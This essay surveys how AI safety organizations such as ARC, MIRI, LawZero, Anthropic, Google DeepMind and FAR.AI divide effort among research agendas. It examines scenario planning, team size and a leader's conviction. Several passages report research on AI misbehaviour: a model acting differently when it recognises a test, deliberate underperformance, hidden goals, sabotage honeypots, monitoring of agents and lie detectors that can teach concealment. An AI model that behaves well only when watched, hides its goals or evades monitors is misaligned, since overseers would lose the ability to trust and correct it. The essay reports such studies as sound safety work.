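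ARC gave up a weak hedge when the evaluators left. If its theory stalls, Christiano can no longer expand the evaluation team instead, and METR's success doesn't add to ARC's budget. The hedge was weak because few theorists could have moved to evaluations without months of learning, and the teams barely worked together. The split had a larger effect on who sets the balance between theory and evaluation. ARC's leaders could set it while both teams belonged to ARC. Now donors set it by choosing which of the two to fund, and researchers by choosing where to apply. Donors who like only one of the agendas no longer have to support the other.

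A spin-out works best if the team could already run itself. In 2024 MIRI considered a similar arrangement for its agent foundations researchers, in which they would become an independent group with their own restricted funding and MIRI would handle the administration. It decided to part ways with them completely. Someone helping the researchers find a new home at first thought this was a serious mistake, but came to believe they would be better off at an institution where people were hopeful about their work. The researchers at that point had no agreed leader or common agenda, both of which METR had when it left ARC.

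### A bet with an early test

Christiano later left day-to-day research at ARC to work on AI safety for the US government, and returned as executive director in 2026. ARC is still small, but it was recruiting a chief of staff and someone to automate its research, and it expected to grow quickly.

ARC's agenda starts from the fact that ordinary testing can miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, a developer who runs it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the problem. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from the model's internal structure instead of from repeated runs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave the example of a chess program that deliberately plays badly in certain games. Because trying is part of what makes the program win, an adequate explanation of its play would lower the estimated chance of winning those games, even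 though it would not include the statement that the program isn't trying. Developers could then use such estimates in training, including for situations they can't safely create in a laboratory.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. It can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

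Staff who join ARC are therefore joining an approach that its own director expects to fail nine times out of ten. However, Christiano thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of discovering this within six to twelve months, because ARC's claim is specific. The claim is that, on any problem, ARC's estimates should improve faster for a given amount of computing power than those from the best experimental method. ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it doesn't scale as well as training. This criterion is much clearer than the general policy on ARC's website, which is to continue with similar theory until ARC becomes more pessimistic or grows enough to branch out.

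ARC also makes enough of its work public for outsiders to disagree with it. It has organized a public contest to improve its methods for estimating the outputs of small random networks, and its site directs readers to a series of posts by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, on the obstacles the agenda faces. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had recently returned to ARC wrote that the organization now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

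None of this removes the risk that everyone at the institute is making the same mistake. One critic of Christiano's post argued that whether a model serves people's intentions depends on those people and their circumstances, so no account of the model's computation could settle it. Responding to a related worry, Christiano said that some philosophical work remains, but that good answers to narrower questions, such as whether an investigation would find something horribly wrong, would get ARC most of the way. If the critic is right, the mistake would undermine nearly everything ARC is trying to do, but only one team's work at a company with six agendas.

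### LawZero

Bengio's institute, LawZero, has a different agenda. Companies increasingly build AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps, and Bengio thinks these agents are the main source of danger. LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, would answer questions with stated probabilities. The institute opened in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors and more than a dozen researchers.

A researcher who thinks that agents are a mistake has few other places to work, which should help LawZero with hiring. Nobody there has to justify that premise to colleagues who build agents. LawZero's system, Scientist AI, could also be useful even if companies keep building agents. It could act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. People could test a guardrail long before the full system existed, which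 would provide the early feedback that MIRI lacked.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail is a weaker hedge than it looks, because the guardrail and the larger plan both need a system whose probabilities people can trust. If Scientist AI turned out to be overconfident, or couldn't keep up with the agents it was monitoring, both would fail. LawZero will probably also spend more than ARC while it waits for results, because training a capable predictor takes far more compute than proving theorems. LawZero is only about eighteen months old, so it is too early to tell whether its approach is working.

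### Can the field be the portfolio?

Defenders of focused institutes can reasonably answer that no single institute has to spread its work across several agendas. Christiano defends ARC this way, arguing that although it is a gamble, at least one project would succeed if enough equally promising ones were tried. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. As with agendas inside one organization, this advantage disappears if the projects all depend on the same assumption.

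In 2018, MIRI counted only three other teams dedicated to the technical problem of AI safety: one at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of the four was a large part of the field, so the failure of one would have mattered more than it does now, when there are dozens of groups.

Those groups may not be diverse. Christiano sorts the large majority of current research into attempts to influence what models learn from training, to stop them from doing harm, and to detect when something has gone wrong. He considers the methods for influencing training "very correlated", because they would all fail at once if highly capable models always learn to game their training, however they are trained. Christiano guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and ARC's work is meant for that case.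 A commenter replied that most alignment work is just more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want, and that no deployed technique has a real chance of scaling. If so, the field is even less diversified than Christiano thinks.

An institute with an unusual agenda contributes more than its odds of success suggest. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. The estimate comes from a post that was also meant to recruit staff, so it isn't neutral, but it is modest, and it shows how a project that will probably fail can still be worth funding. Christiano thinks most alignment research should go into building scientific understanding rather than projects like ARC's.

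The defence also assumes that the field can learn from a failed bet and use the people and money elsewhere. MIRI said publicly that its 2017 research had failed, but most of the work was private, so others had little information for working out why. In 2024 a reader was still asking for a postmortem of the agent foundations research. Moving people is also harder between institutes than within a company, where a director can quickly give a researcher a new project, because changing institutes takes applications, interviews and perhaps a grant.

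### Staff and donors after a failed bet

Abram Demski worked on MIRI's agent foundations team until MIRI closed it at the end of June 2024. In August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reported having been out of a job for a little over a month, with no funding secured. Much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year had gone to the discussions that led to the closure, and then to grant applications and looking for work. Demski was an experienced researcher, and MIRI had no complaint about the quality of the team's work. Demski bore part of the disruption of changing agendas that a multi-agenda organization would have absorbed.

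The institute itself was much safer. At the end of 2024 MIRI expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, partly because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and partly because its research programme had shrunk. Donors who had known MIRI as a research institute therefore helped fund its move into communications and policy. MIRI said it didn't know how many of its research donors would fund the new strategy.

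In 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven, a governance team and a small amount of remaining alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It had spent about $7.1 million that year, expected to spend around $8 million in 2026, and was holding its first fundraiser in six years. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. About 155 returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, and about 195 new donors gave the rest. Then Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

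MIRI's funding survived the loss of its original agenda, but two donors supplied almost four times as much as the whole fundraiser. An institute without such backers might have had to shrink or close. MIRI's experience also gives donors a reason to decide beforehand what they want to fund. MIRI now tells them that it wants the freedom to try many things without justifying each one exhaustively, which suits donors who trust its leaders' judgement. Donors who care more about a particular line of research can restrict their gifts to that work, or fund the researchers directly so that they keep the money if the institute changes its agenda.

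## How do organizations with several agendas divide their effort?

An organization with several agendas can give its researchers other work when one agenda fails, which MIRI struggled to do. But its leaders have to keep deciding how many people to assign to each agenda. Three organizations have publicly described their approaches. Anthropic originally planned around how hard the safety problem might turn out to be. Google DeepMind divides its safety group mainly by the job each team does. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, builds much of its portfolio from what individual researchers propose.

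### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult it will be to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic was uncertain which was right because it thought even the next few models were hard to predict, let alone much later ones, though some safety researchers had strong opinions about the difficulty.

In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI are already nearly good enough. In Constitutional AI, a model helps to train itself using a written set of principles. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

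Anthropic then divided its safety research into two broad kinds. One is developing methods for training models to behave well, and the other is investigating whether those methods really worked and will keep working on stronger models. How each kind is used depends on the scenario.

| Scenario | Training methods | Tests and understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers build beneficial systems sooner | Show that those systems are safe |
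| Intermediate | May be what prevents a catastrophe | Find flaws in the training methods and check that the remaining risk is low |
| Pessimistic | Their failure is a sign that the problem can't be solved | Supply the evidence for persuading others to stop |

Anthropic listed six more specific agendas, two of them mainly about training. Process-oriented learning rewards a model for following steps that people understand and approve of, rather than for reaching the right result by any means. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising route to safe systems up to human level and somewhat beyond, but had more hope for scalable oversight with systems more capable than that.

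The other agendas were mostly about finding out what the training had done. Researchers studying generalization tried to trace a model's outputs back to its training data, to learn whether a worrying answer repeated text from that data or reflected how the model would act in general. Others trained small, harmless models to be deceptive, hoping to forecast when the same tendency would appear in larger ones. Work on societal impacts fits the optimistic scenario best, because the main dangers in that scenario would be misuse and economic disruption.

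The remaining agenda was interpretability, which Anthropic called a "big, risky bet". If the training methods appear to succeed and the models behave well even in tests designed to tempt them into misbehaving, this could mean that the problem was easy, or that the models are deceptive enough to pretend, which would be one of the worst cases. Anthropic thought telling these apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability and almost impossible with other methods. The work was risky because Anthropic hoped for something like a code review of an entire model, but researchers had explained only small language models and parts of larger networks.

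Interpretability therefore complements the training agendas. It becomes more valuable if they seem to succeed, because someone then has to decide whether to believe the result. It is also a partial substitute, since Anthropic considered it the most promising approach in the harder intermediate cases, where improving existing training methods would not be enough.

To decide how many people each agenda should get, an organization also needs to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much its work would change the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the optimistic scenario has a probability of 0.5, the intermediate one 0.3 and the pessimistic one 0.2, and that a team could raise the chance of a good outcome by 1, 10 and 2 percentage points respectively. Multiplying each gain by the scenario's probability gives 0.5, 3 and 0.4 points, so the team should plan mostly for the intermediate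 scenario, even though the optimistic one is more likely. Anthropic reasoned in roughly this way when it aimed its programme mainly at intermediate scenarios, although it gave no probabilities.

Anthropic also promised to adjust its allocation quickly as it learned which scenario it was in. That may be difficult, because Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Its solution was to assume the pessimistic scenario was possible until there was enough evidence against it. Under that rule, a run of good training results would not be a reason to cut back on tests.

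### What has changed at Anthropic

Anthropic now presents its research by team. In July 2026, its *Research* named five: Alignment, Interpretability, Economic Research, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team, which studies what frontier models mean for areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Anthropic has grouped the last three in the Anthropic Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The institute is meant to tell the public what the company is learning as it builds frontier systems, which is close to the warning role that the 2023 plan gave to research in a pessimistic scenario.

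Anthropic says its Alignment team's work now falls under two headings: alignment training, and evaluation and oversight. These are close to the two kinds of research in the 2023 plan. A newer part of the training work is designing Claude's persona, the character the model should have as an assistant. Process-oriented learning no longer has a heading, but Anthropic could easily still be pursuing the idea within another project.

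Interpretability has changed more visibly. Anthropic describes its early work as mapping the mechanisms inside models, and says it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to catch unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. In one recent project, researchers trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Interpretability is still a bet, but probably a less risky one than in 2023, because parts of it can now be useful even if no one fully explains a model.

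Some of Anthropic's planning also starts with its researchers. For *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team each described problems they thought were important, and their answers were then sorted into categories. A list of agendas may therefore partly describe what people already wanted to do. It also gives little information about staffing, and a list of teams would not show Anthropic's staff transfers in 2026.

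### Google DeepMind's safety areas

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is the company's main group working on technical ways to prevent existential risks from AI. In early 2025 its two broad themes were alignment research and the Frontier Safety Framework. The alignment research included amplified oversight and interpretability, and the framework was a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company should look for and what protections they would require. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar grouped the team's work into seven areas.

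| Area | Its job | Recent work or change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent control and monitorability | Catch or contain AI agents that misbehave | Built monitoring into agents that Google uses internally |
| Deep Alignment | Align current Gemini models in ways that should carry over to later ones | A relatively new area |
| Language model interpretability | Understand models and make use of their internals | Moved most effort away from sparse autoencoders |
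| Amplified oversight | Let weaker overseers train stronger systems | Mostly experiments on debate |
| Alignment evaluations | Test whether a model would misbehave given the chance | Built sabotage tests from real situations |
| Frontier Safety | Assess severe risks and guide the company's decisions about them | Spread from this group to many teams across Google |
| Causal Alignment | Develop a theory of agents' beliefs and goals | Proved that generally capable agents must learn a model of the world |

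Most of these areas are functions, such as training, testing and monitoring. Frontier Safety is closer to a division by threat, because the framework treats dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation separately. The areas also overlap. For example, the control researchers study whether models' written reasoning is readable, and the risk assessors use the results when they report on a new Gemini model.

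The areas don't correspond exactly to teams, either. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists seven groups at Google DeepMind, but they don't match the seven areas. One group works on loss of control, covering both control and alignment evaluations, and another consists of engineers who work on automating alignment research. These differences make it hard to estimate the size of an area from a list of teams.

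Dividing effort sensibly within an area can be hard, as it is in alignment evaluations. Shah and Farquhar think projects there are usually important or tractable but not both, so the team looks for useful work in between. It builds honeypots, which are situations where a misaligned model might attempt sabotage but a well-behaved one almost certainly wouldn't. Taking these situations from real deployments makes it harder for a model to realize that it is being tested. Shah and Farquhar doubt that honeypots would catch a very competent schemer, but think they might catch an early one. The team has also built Gram, an automated auditing system that focuses on sabotage and produces more realistic tests than the tool it was developed from.

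### More work on current models

Shah and Farquhar say the field is in its "midgame", and the group now puts more effort into getting its methods into production. Interpretability researchers helped to build probes, which classify a model's internal activity, into Gemini's defences against misuse, a complicated change that affected many parts of Google's infrastructure. In 2025, Google DeepMind had set up an Applied Interpretability subteam for this sort of work. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, expect a growing fraction of the group's effort to go into implementation, mainly through Deep Alignment and control.

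Deep Alignment is the clearest change of policy. The group used to avoid problems that were already priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future dangers. Shah and Farquhar now give three reasons for working on them, including that progress on current models is likely to transfer to later systems that substantially accelerate AI research.

Another reason is path dependence, where early choices affect what is possible later. For instance, models currently tend to reason in language that people can read, and developers' training choices could preserve this or gradually destroy it. The last reason is that time may be short. If a near-future Gemini model is the one that starts driving AI research, somebody will have to align that model.

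The case for Deep Alignment is stronger because these reasons don't all depend on the same assumption. If methods tested on current models transferred badly, the first reason would fail, but a near-future model doing AI research would still need aligning. If progress turned out to be slow, the argument from short timelines would no longer apply, but path dependence might matter more. So far the team has studied how different stages of training affect Gemini's safety, why simple filters on the training examples fail, and whether synthetic documents can teach a model good principles.

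Farquhar and Shah think that the group's earlier focus on future systems probably made it late to some good opportunities with present ones, such as work inspired by the persona selection model, a theory Anthropic published about why training tends to produce human-like assistants. But arguments about much more capable systems still motivate a lot of the group's research, and it plans to keep investing in amplified oversight because alignment is the only approach its leaders know of that might work for very powerful AI.

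In a February 2025 recruitment post for Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah listed six things the team hoped to achieve that year with this mixture of work, and guessed that it would manage four or five. The team clearly achieved some of these, including publishing a roadmap for AGI safety. It also aimed to show that some form of debate could beat strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task. As of July 2026 it had not published its debate experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether it succeeded.

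### How FAR.AI starts, staffs and ends agendas

FAR.AI opened in July 2022 and from early on presented itself as an alternative to institutes that commit to a single research agenda. According to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it looks for agendas too large for an individual academic and unsuited to the interests of a for-profit company. It explores several and expands the most promising ones.

Organizations often start a new agenda by hiring someone to lead it. FAR.AI's 2026 advertisement for a Research Lead asks applicants for either a clear agenda or a strong record in an area that they could develop into an agenda within a few months. Promising applicants write one or two pages on how their research would lead to real-world change. They then give a talk to the research staff and do a five-day paid work trial, after which a panel decides. The process takes an applicant about 50 hours and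 lets the institute test an agenda fairly cheaply before paying for a team.

In its advertisement, FAR.AI seeks leads for five "pods": applied interpretability, scalable oversight, adversarial robustness, auditing, and the risks of AI persuasion. It also has an open track for senior researchers with a strong idea outside these areas. The directors can therefore say where they see gaps and still leave room for ideas they hadn't thought of.

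The lead is then responsible for building a team, sometimes with an engineer as co-leader. FAR.AI discourages people who would rather work alone from applying, because it wants agendas that other excellent researchers will choose to join. Engineers typically join an existing line of work. *Senior Research Engineer*, another of the institute's advertisements, mentions plans covering three to six months. A lead can also help direct grants to outside researchers who extend the agenda.

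FAR.AI says much less about how agendas end, and it has not published deadlines or targets that an agenda must meet to continue. In 2023 its three main areas were robustness, value alignment (teaching models what people want) and model evaluation. Its current *Research* page lists two agendas, one on security and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and one on deception. Robustness work continues within the first, and methods for inspecting a model's internals now help with the second. Value alignment is no longer listed, and an outsider can't tell whether the results were poor, the researchers left or other work became more urgent.

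An agenda can also end because it succeeds. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, told Cognitive Revolution in *Full-Stack AI Safety* that most nonprofits choose one part of the long path from an idea to its use by companies or governments. When they try to hand over a result, Gleave said, there is often nobody to take it. FAR.AI therefore tries to cover the whole path. Its deception agenda, for example, began with small experiments on training models against lie detectors. The next step was to repeat them on large public models and try hard to make the method fail before asking developers to adopt it.

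Covering more stages of an agenda makes it more likely that a good result will be used, but it doesn't protect an organization if the underlying research fails. If lie detectors turn out to teach models to hide their deception better, which FAR.AI found can happen under some training conditions, the later stages of that agenda will have nothing to promote. FAR.AI's other agendas protect it against such a failure.

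### Scenarios, functions and proposals

Dividing work by scenario is useful mainly for finding gaps. It makes leaders ask what they would have left if their favourite methods failed, which is why interpretability has a place in Anthropic's plan. But one agenda can serve several scenarios, and nobody knows which scenario is real, so it's difficult to assign teams or budgets by scenario.

Work is easier to manage when it is divided by function. If Google DeepMind needs monitors for its agents, one group can build them and work with the security staff who will run them. But even a sensible division can hide an assumption that several groups share. For example, monitors and evaluators may both depend on models' reasoning being readable. Farquhar and Shah plan to reduce that dependence with more control research for models whose reasoning people can't monitor.

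Proposals draw on researchers' knowledge and interests, which leaders may not share. But the resulting portfolio depends on who happens to apply. Nobody may offer to do a tedious evaluation that three other agendas need, while several applicants may want to work on that year's fashionable topic. FAR.AI's named pods partly address this problem.

In practice, organizations mix these methods. Google DeepMind has areas based on functions, but it explained in 2025 that it generally doesn't assign people to topics within them, except to some extent in Frontier Safety. Staff could choose a project if they persuaded Shah that it had a plausible route to making AI safer and found enough collaborators to keep it moving. Shah's own views drove about half of the team's priorities, according to a guess by Shah that the post called a "completely made up number". This seems a reasonable arrangement for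 a large group, because the areas make it likely that someone covers each essential job, and the researchers closest to the work choose the projects.

### Are the teams too small?

Dividing staff among several agendas can leave each team too small to achieve much. This was a serious problem for FAR.AI in 2023, when it had five technical staff for three research areas, or fewer than two people for each. In the university data, critical mass was about six people even in applied mathematics. FAR.AI said at the time that it wished it could cultivate more agendas but that its researchers and engineers had limited time.

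Growth has weakened the objection. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced a plan to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Splitting 30 people evenly among the five named pods would put six in each. That is probably enough for a team with a good leader, but it leaves little room for a sixth or seventh agenda.

The larger organizations have other ways to avoid tiny teams. Anthropic tells applicants that it works as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", so its long list of topics doesn't necessarily mean it has many isolated groups. Google DeepMind's rule about finding collaborators should prevent most projects in which one discouraged person would work alone. Its research areas also share tools. For example, the interpretability researchers built agents that quickly show how a new training technique has changed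 a model's behaviour, and these agents have already helped several Deep Alignment projects.

Organizations can also cover more agendas by working with outside researchers. Shah wrote in 2025 that about ten team members had supervised roughly 50 external researchers over the previous year, producing about 25 papers. Shah was more likely to suggest external supervision for important work that didn't need a frontier company's resources and didn't seem likely to be used in Google's own systems. But outside work takes up senior people's time. *FAR.AI Grant Program*, which describes a $12 million fund, limits applications to researchers nominated by trusted experts because FAR.AI doesn't have the capacity to evaluate more.

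The objection is hard to judge more precisely because these organizations publish lists of agendas but seldom say what share of people or compute each one gets. Anthropic's website lists the number of posts from each team, which in one recent count was 51 for Alignment and 35 for Interpretability. These numbers are a poor guide to staffing, because a post might represent a week's work or a year's.

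Hiring is a better clue to where an organization wants to grow. Google DeepMind's job posting *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* lists Deep Alignment, stress testing of alignment, interpretability, agent control and amplified oversight as priorities. It omits Causal Alignment and Frontier Safety, though Frontier Safety may be hiring through other teams at Google. For this group, shares of staff would be more informative than shares of compute. Shah estimated in 2025 that a modest percentage increase in people would be about ten times as useful as the same percentage increase in compute, and said that compute wasn't holding back any current project.

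Without such figures, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it has adjusted its allocation as it promised in 2023, or how much effort it ever put into interpretability. Companies may have good reasons to keep exact numbers private, since competitors could learn from them. Publishing rounded shares of staff once a year would reveal much less, and would still let outsiders see whether an agenda listed on a company's website was a major commitment or the work of two people.

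## How far should a leader's conviction decide the agenda?

The share of staff working on an agenda would show how much an organization has committed to it, but not whose judgement was behind the commitment, which is often mostly one person's. A leader with strong views can keep people on a difficult line of research for years. This is valuable if the leader is right, but if not, the organization may carry on long after it should have stopped.

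### Reasons to back a conviction

Research that takes years often looks bad along the way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization starts ten agendas, two of which would succeed if they ran for four years. It reviews each agenda after the first, second and third years, and each review has a 30% chance of stopping a good agenda and a 60% chance of stopping a poor one. A good agenda then has only a 34% (0.7³) chance of lasting four years, and the organization uses about 26 team-years for each success. A leader who ignored the reviews and ran all ten agendas to the end would use 40 team-years for two successes, or 20 for each.

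Reviews that unreliable are worse than no reviews. But if they wrongly stopped only 10% of good agendas, the team-years needed per success would fall to about 14. Protecting an agenda from review therefore makes sense mainly when the reviewers are poor judges of it, which is a real possibility in a field with such weak feedback.

Unusual proposals also do badly in votes. If each of five leaders independently has a one-in-five chance of liking an unusual proposal, a majority will approve it about 6% of the time. If any one of them can fund it alone, the chance rises to 67%. Letting leaders fund proposals alone also lets more bad ideas through, so it makes sense only while each attempt is small.

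Agreement also saves time, as it did at MIRI. A leader who is already convinced can start hiring before there is enough evidence to persuade a sceptic.

Researchers disagreed about how much to protect curiosity-driven work after Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that its interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. One commenter objected to the team's emphasis on working out in advance how a project would help, noting that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps, so anyone who thinks such steps can reduce the risk enough should usually prefer them. Newton and Darwin are also selective examples, since we rarely hear about people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing.

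### Chris Olah's bet

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is probably the best-known case in AI safety of a researcher whose conviction became an agenda. Olah worked on interpretability at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and then led a team at OpenAI. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, an essay from Olah's time at OpenAI, credits Olah with a part in many of the most exciting interpretability results of the previous five years. It describes looking at problems from Olah's point of view as extremely valuable, and as something few others in the safety community could do. A committee of safety researchers might not have given Olah's agenda much support at the time.

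Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could understand the inside of these models. He describes Olah as one of the first to try systematically. Amodei was at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic during this work, so he is hardly a neutral observer, but it also meant that Olah had a chief executive who already believed in it.

Before Anthropic existed, some of its staff had found that parts of vision models form circuits people can understand. By March 2023 they had also found a mechanism that seemed to drive much of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Interpretability was still only one of the company's six safety agendas, and Anthropic called it "just our current direction", so even a very strong conviction didn't decide the whole portfolio.

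### What the bet produced

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a model's algorithms, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Some of its findings had unexpected uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford defence of the field, reports that discovering induction heads, the mechanism behind in-context learning, led to better state space models, an alternative design for language models. This practical success mainly makes AI more capable, which is not a safety team's purpose.

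The clearest benefit for safety came in 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. A team of five led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing tests and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%.

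In 2023, Anthropic hoped interpretability could distinguish a safe model from one that only looks safe, and this result comes close to that. The result may be flawed, because the subtracted pattern might also have contained something that made the model behave worse. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers considered this and thought it unlikely.

In another Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Interpretability tools helped, but the investigators also had documents that included the suspicious training material, and some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of those documents. Someone investigating a real misaligned model might not have such documents.

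None of this required explaining a whole model, which nobody can do yet. On Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler ways of finding the pattern, despite the field's extensive work on them. The agenda has therefore proved useful, but in a different way from the one that first made it attractive. It is hard to know how much of the benefit a cheaper programme would have produced, since a team that had never tried to reverse-engineer a model could perhaps have found the same pattern. But when the tests stopped working, Anthropic already had people with the skills to look for it, because the company had backed the agenda for years.

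### The charge of deference

In a reply to Google DeepMind's announcement, one writer blamed "genius worship culture" for keeping the field on one approach for so long. The writer named Olah, calling him a close friend of the field's inner circle, and thought the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

The writer was almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In the comment, the writer mentions deliberately leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper whose lead author was Hendrycks. That omission gives the charge some weight, because it shows that the writer already had doubts about interpretability in 2021. But Hendrycks has long promoted other agendas, and so isn't a disinterested judge of this one.

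Enough readers disagreed that the writer added a note expressing surprise. One commenter accepted the criticism and extended it to society in general, but thought having heroes can be healthy. Another argued that a few people have far more impact than most, but agreed that the community overvalues theory and curiosity compared with simple methods that work. The discussion then turned to how much great individuals matter in history. Nobody gave an example of a researcher or funder who had chosen interpretability because of Olah's reputation.

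There are other explanations for the field's persistence. Many researchers find reverse-engineering more satisfying than the alternatives, and they might have chosen it without a famous advocate. They also lacked good tests of progress. Criticism was available to them, since *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* publicly attacked the field before Google DeepMind changed direction. Its author had struggled to answer when someone at a talk asked what the point of the work was, and had never seen industry use one of the field's popular techniques.

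Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did not simply defer to their boss. When they announced the change, they thanked Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team, for having been right about many of their points well before they were. Shah had evidently doubted their earlier approach but let them pursue it. They may still have been deferring to Olah, who worked for a different company. If so, an organization can tolerate disagreement internally and still follow a fashion set elsewhere.

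### What happens when a star scientist dies

Deference to leading scientists is easier to study in a field that has thousands of them, such as the life sciences. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups articles by content to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

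After a star died, the number of papers by the star's past collaborators fell by 20.7%, relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and within five years this increase fully offset the collaborators' decline. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most cited 1% of biomedical articles rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise.

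Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on different literature, and they generally added new ideas without overturning the old ones.

The stars don't seem to have deliberately excluded outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% in subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited stars, compared with less than 4% in the others. Azoulay and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that a star's influence can persist after death. Outsiders' output did not clearly rise where relatively many of the star's former collaborators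 had served on grant panels.

A research director may therefore discourage alternatives without ever rejecting one. The effect could well be stronger inside an organization, because the director also decides who gets hired, and an outsider with a different approach can't simply start publishing there. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their figures to sciences with a different structure, and frontier AI research depends much more on a few large, expensive teams than most biomedical research does.

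The study doesn't support doing without strong leaders, either. Collaborators published much less once their star had gone, so the stars had probably made them more productive. The subfields lacked newcomers with other ideas, and an organization can recruit such people while its leader is still there.

### Do leaders cling to their own failures?

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment is the classic evidence that people persist with a failing choice because they made it themselves. Participants played the chief financial officer of a struggling company. Some chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10 million for development, while others learned that someone else had chosen. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two lines. People gave a failing line far more money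 if they had chosen it themselves.

This result is less secure than its fame suggests. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the experiment in Economics and Business Review (2021) with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more participants than Staw had. Participants gave more to whichever line was doing better, and who had made the first decision had no detectable effect. But the replication left out a step that may matter. Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. A leader who has publicly defended an agenda is more like Staw's participants than those in the replication.

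Other attempts have had mixed results. Earlier researchers found the effect in simulated management decisions but not in marketing ones, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support.

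Some leaders probably do cling to their own ideas, but an organization shouldn't assume that all of them will. MIRI's leaders ended their own main project and announced its failure. The experiments also leave out much of what makes stopping hard in real life. Participants in an imaginary company don't have to tell staff who joined because of the agenda, or donors who were promised results, that the work is ending.

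### Keeping more than one view alive

A leader's conviction is a good enough reason to start an agenda and protect it for an agreed period, but a poor reason to let that leader alone decide whether it is working. The table lists several arrangements that could give other people a say. Safety organizations have publicly described at least a weak version of each, but the stronger versions are so far only ideas.

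| Arrangement | Documented example | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate team leads | FAR.AI's research leads build their own teams | Each lead has a budget that the director can't take back during the year |
| Reserved exploratory time | Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers explore freely for a limited period | Everyone has a fixed share of time for work outside the main agenda |
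| Written dissent | MIRI included a colleague's disagreement in its 2024 strategy announcement | Someone writes the case against each agenda before leaders renew it |
| Outside reviewers | ARC directs readers to a former researcher's criticisms | Reviewers whom the leader didn't choose see unpublished results |
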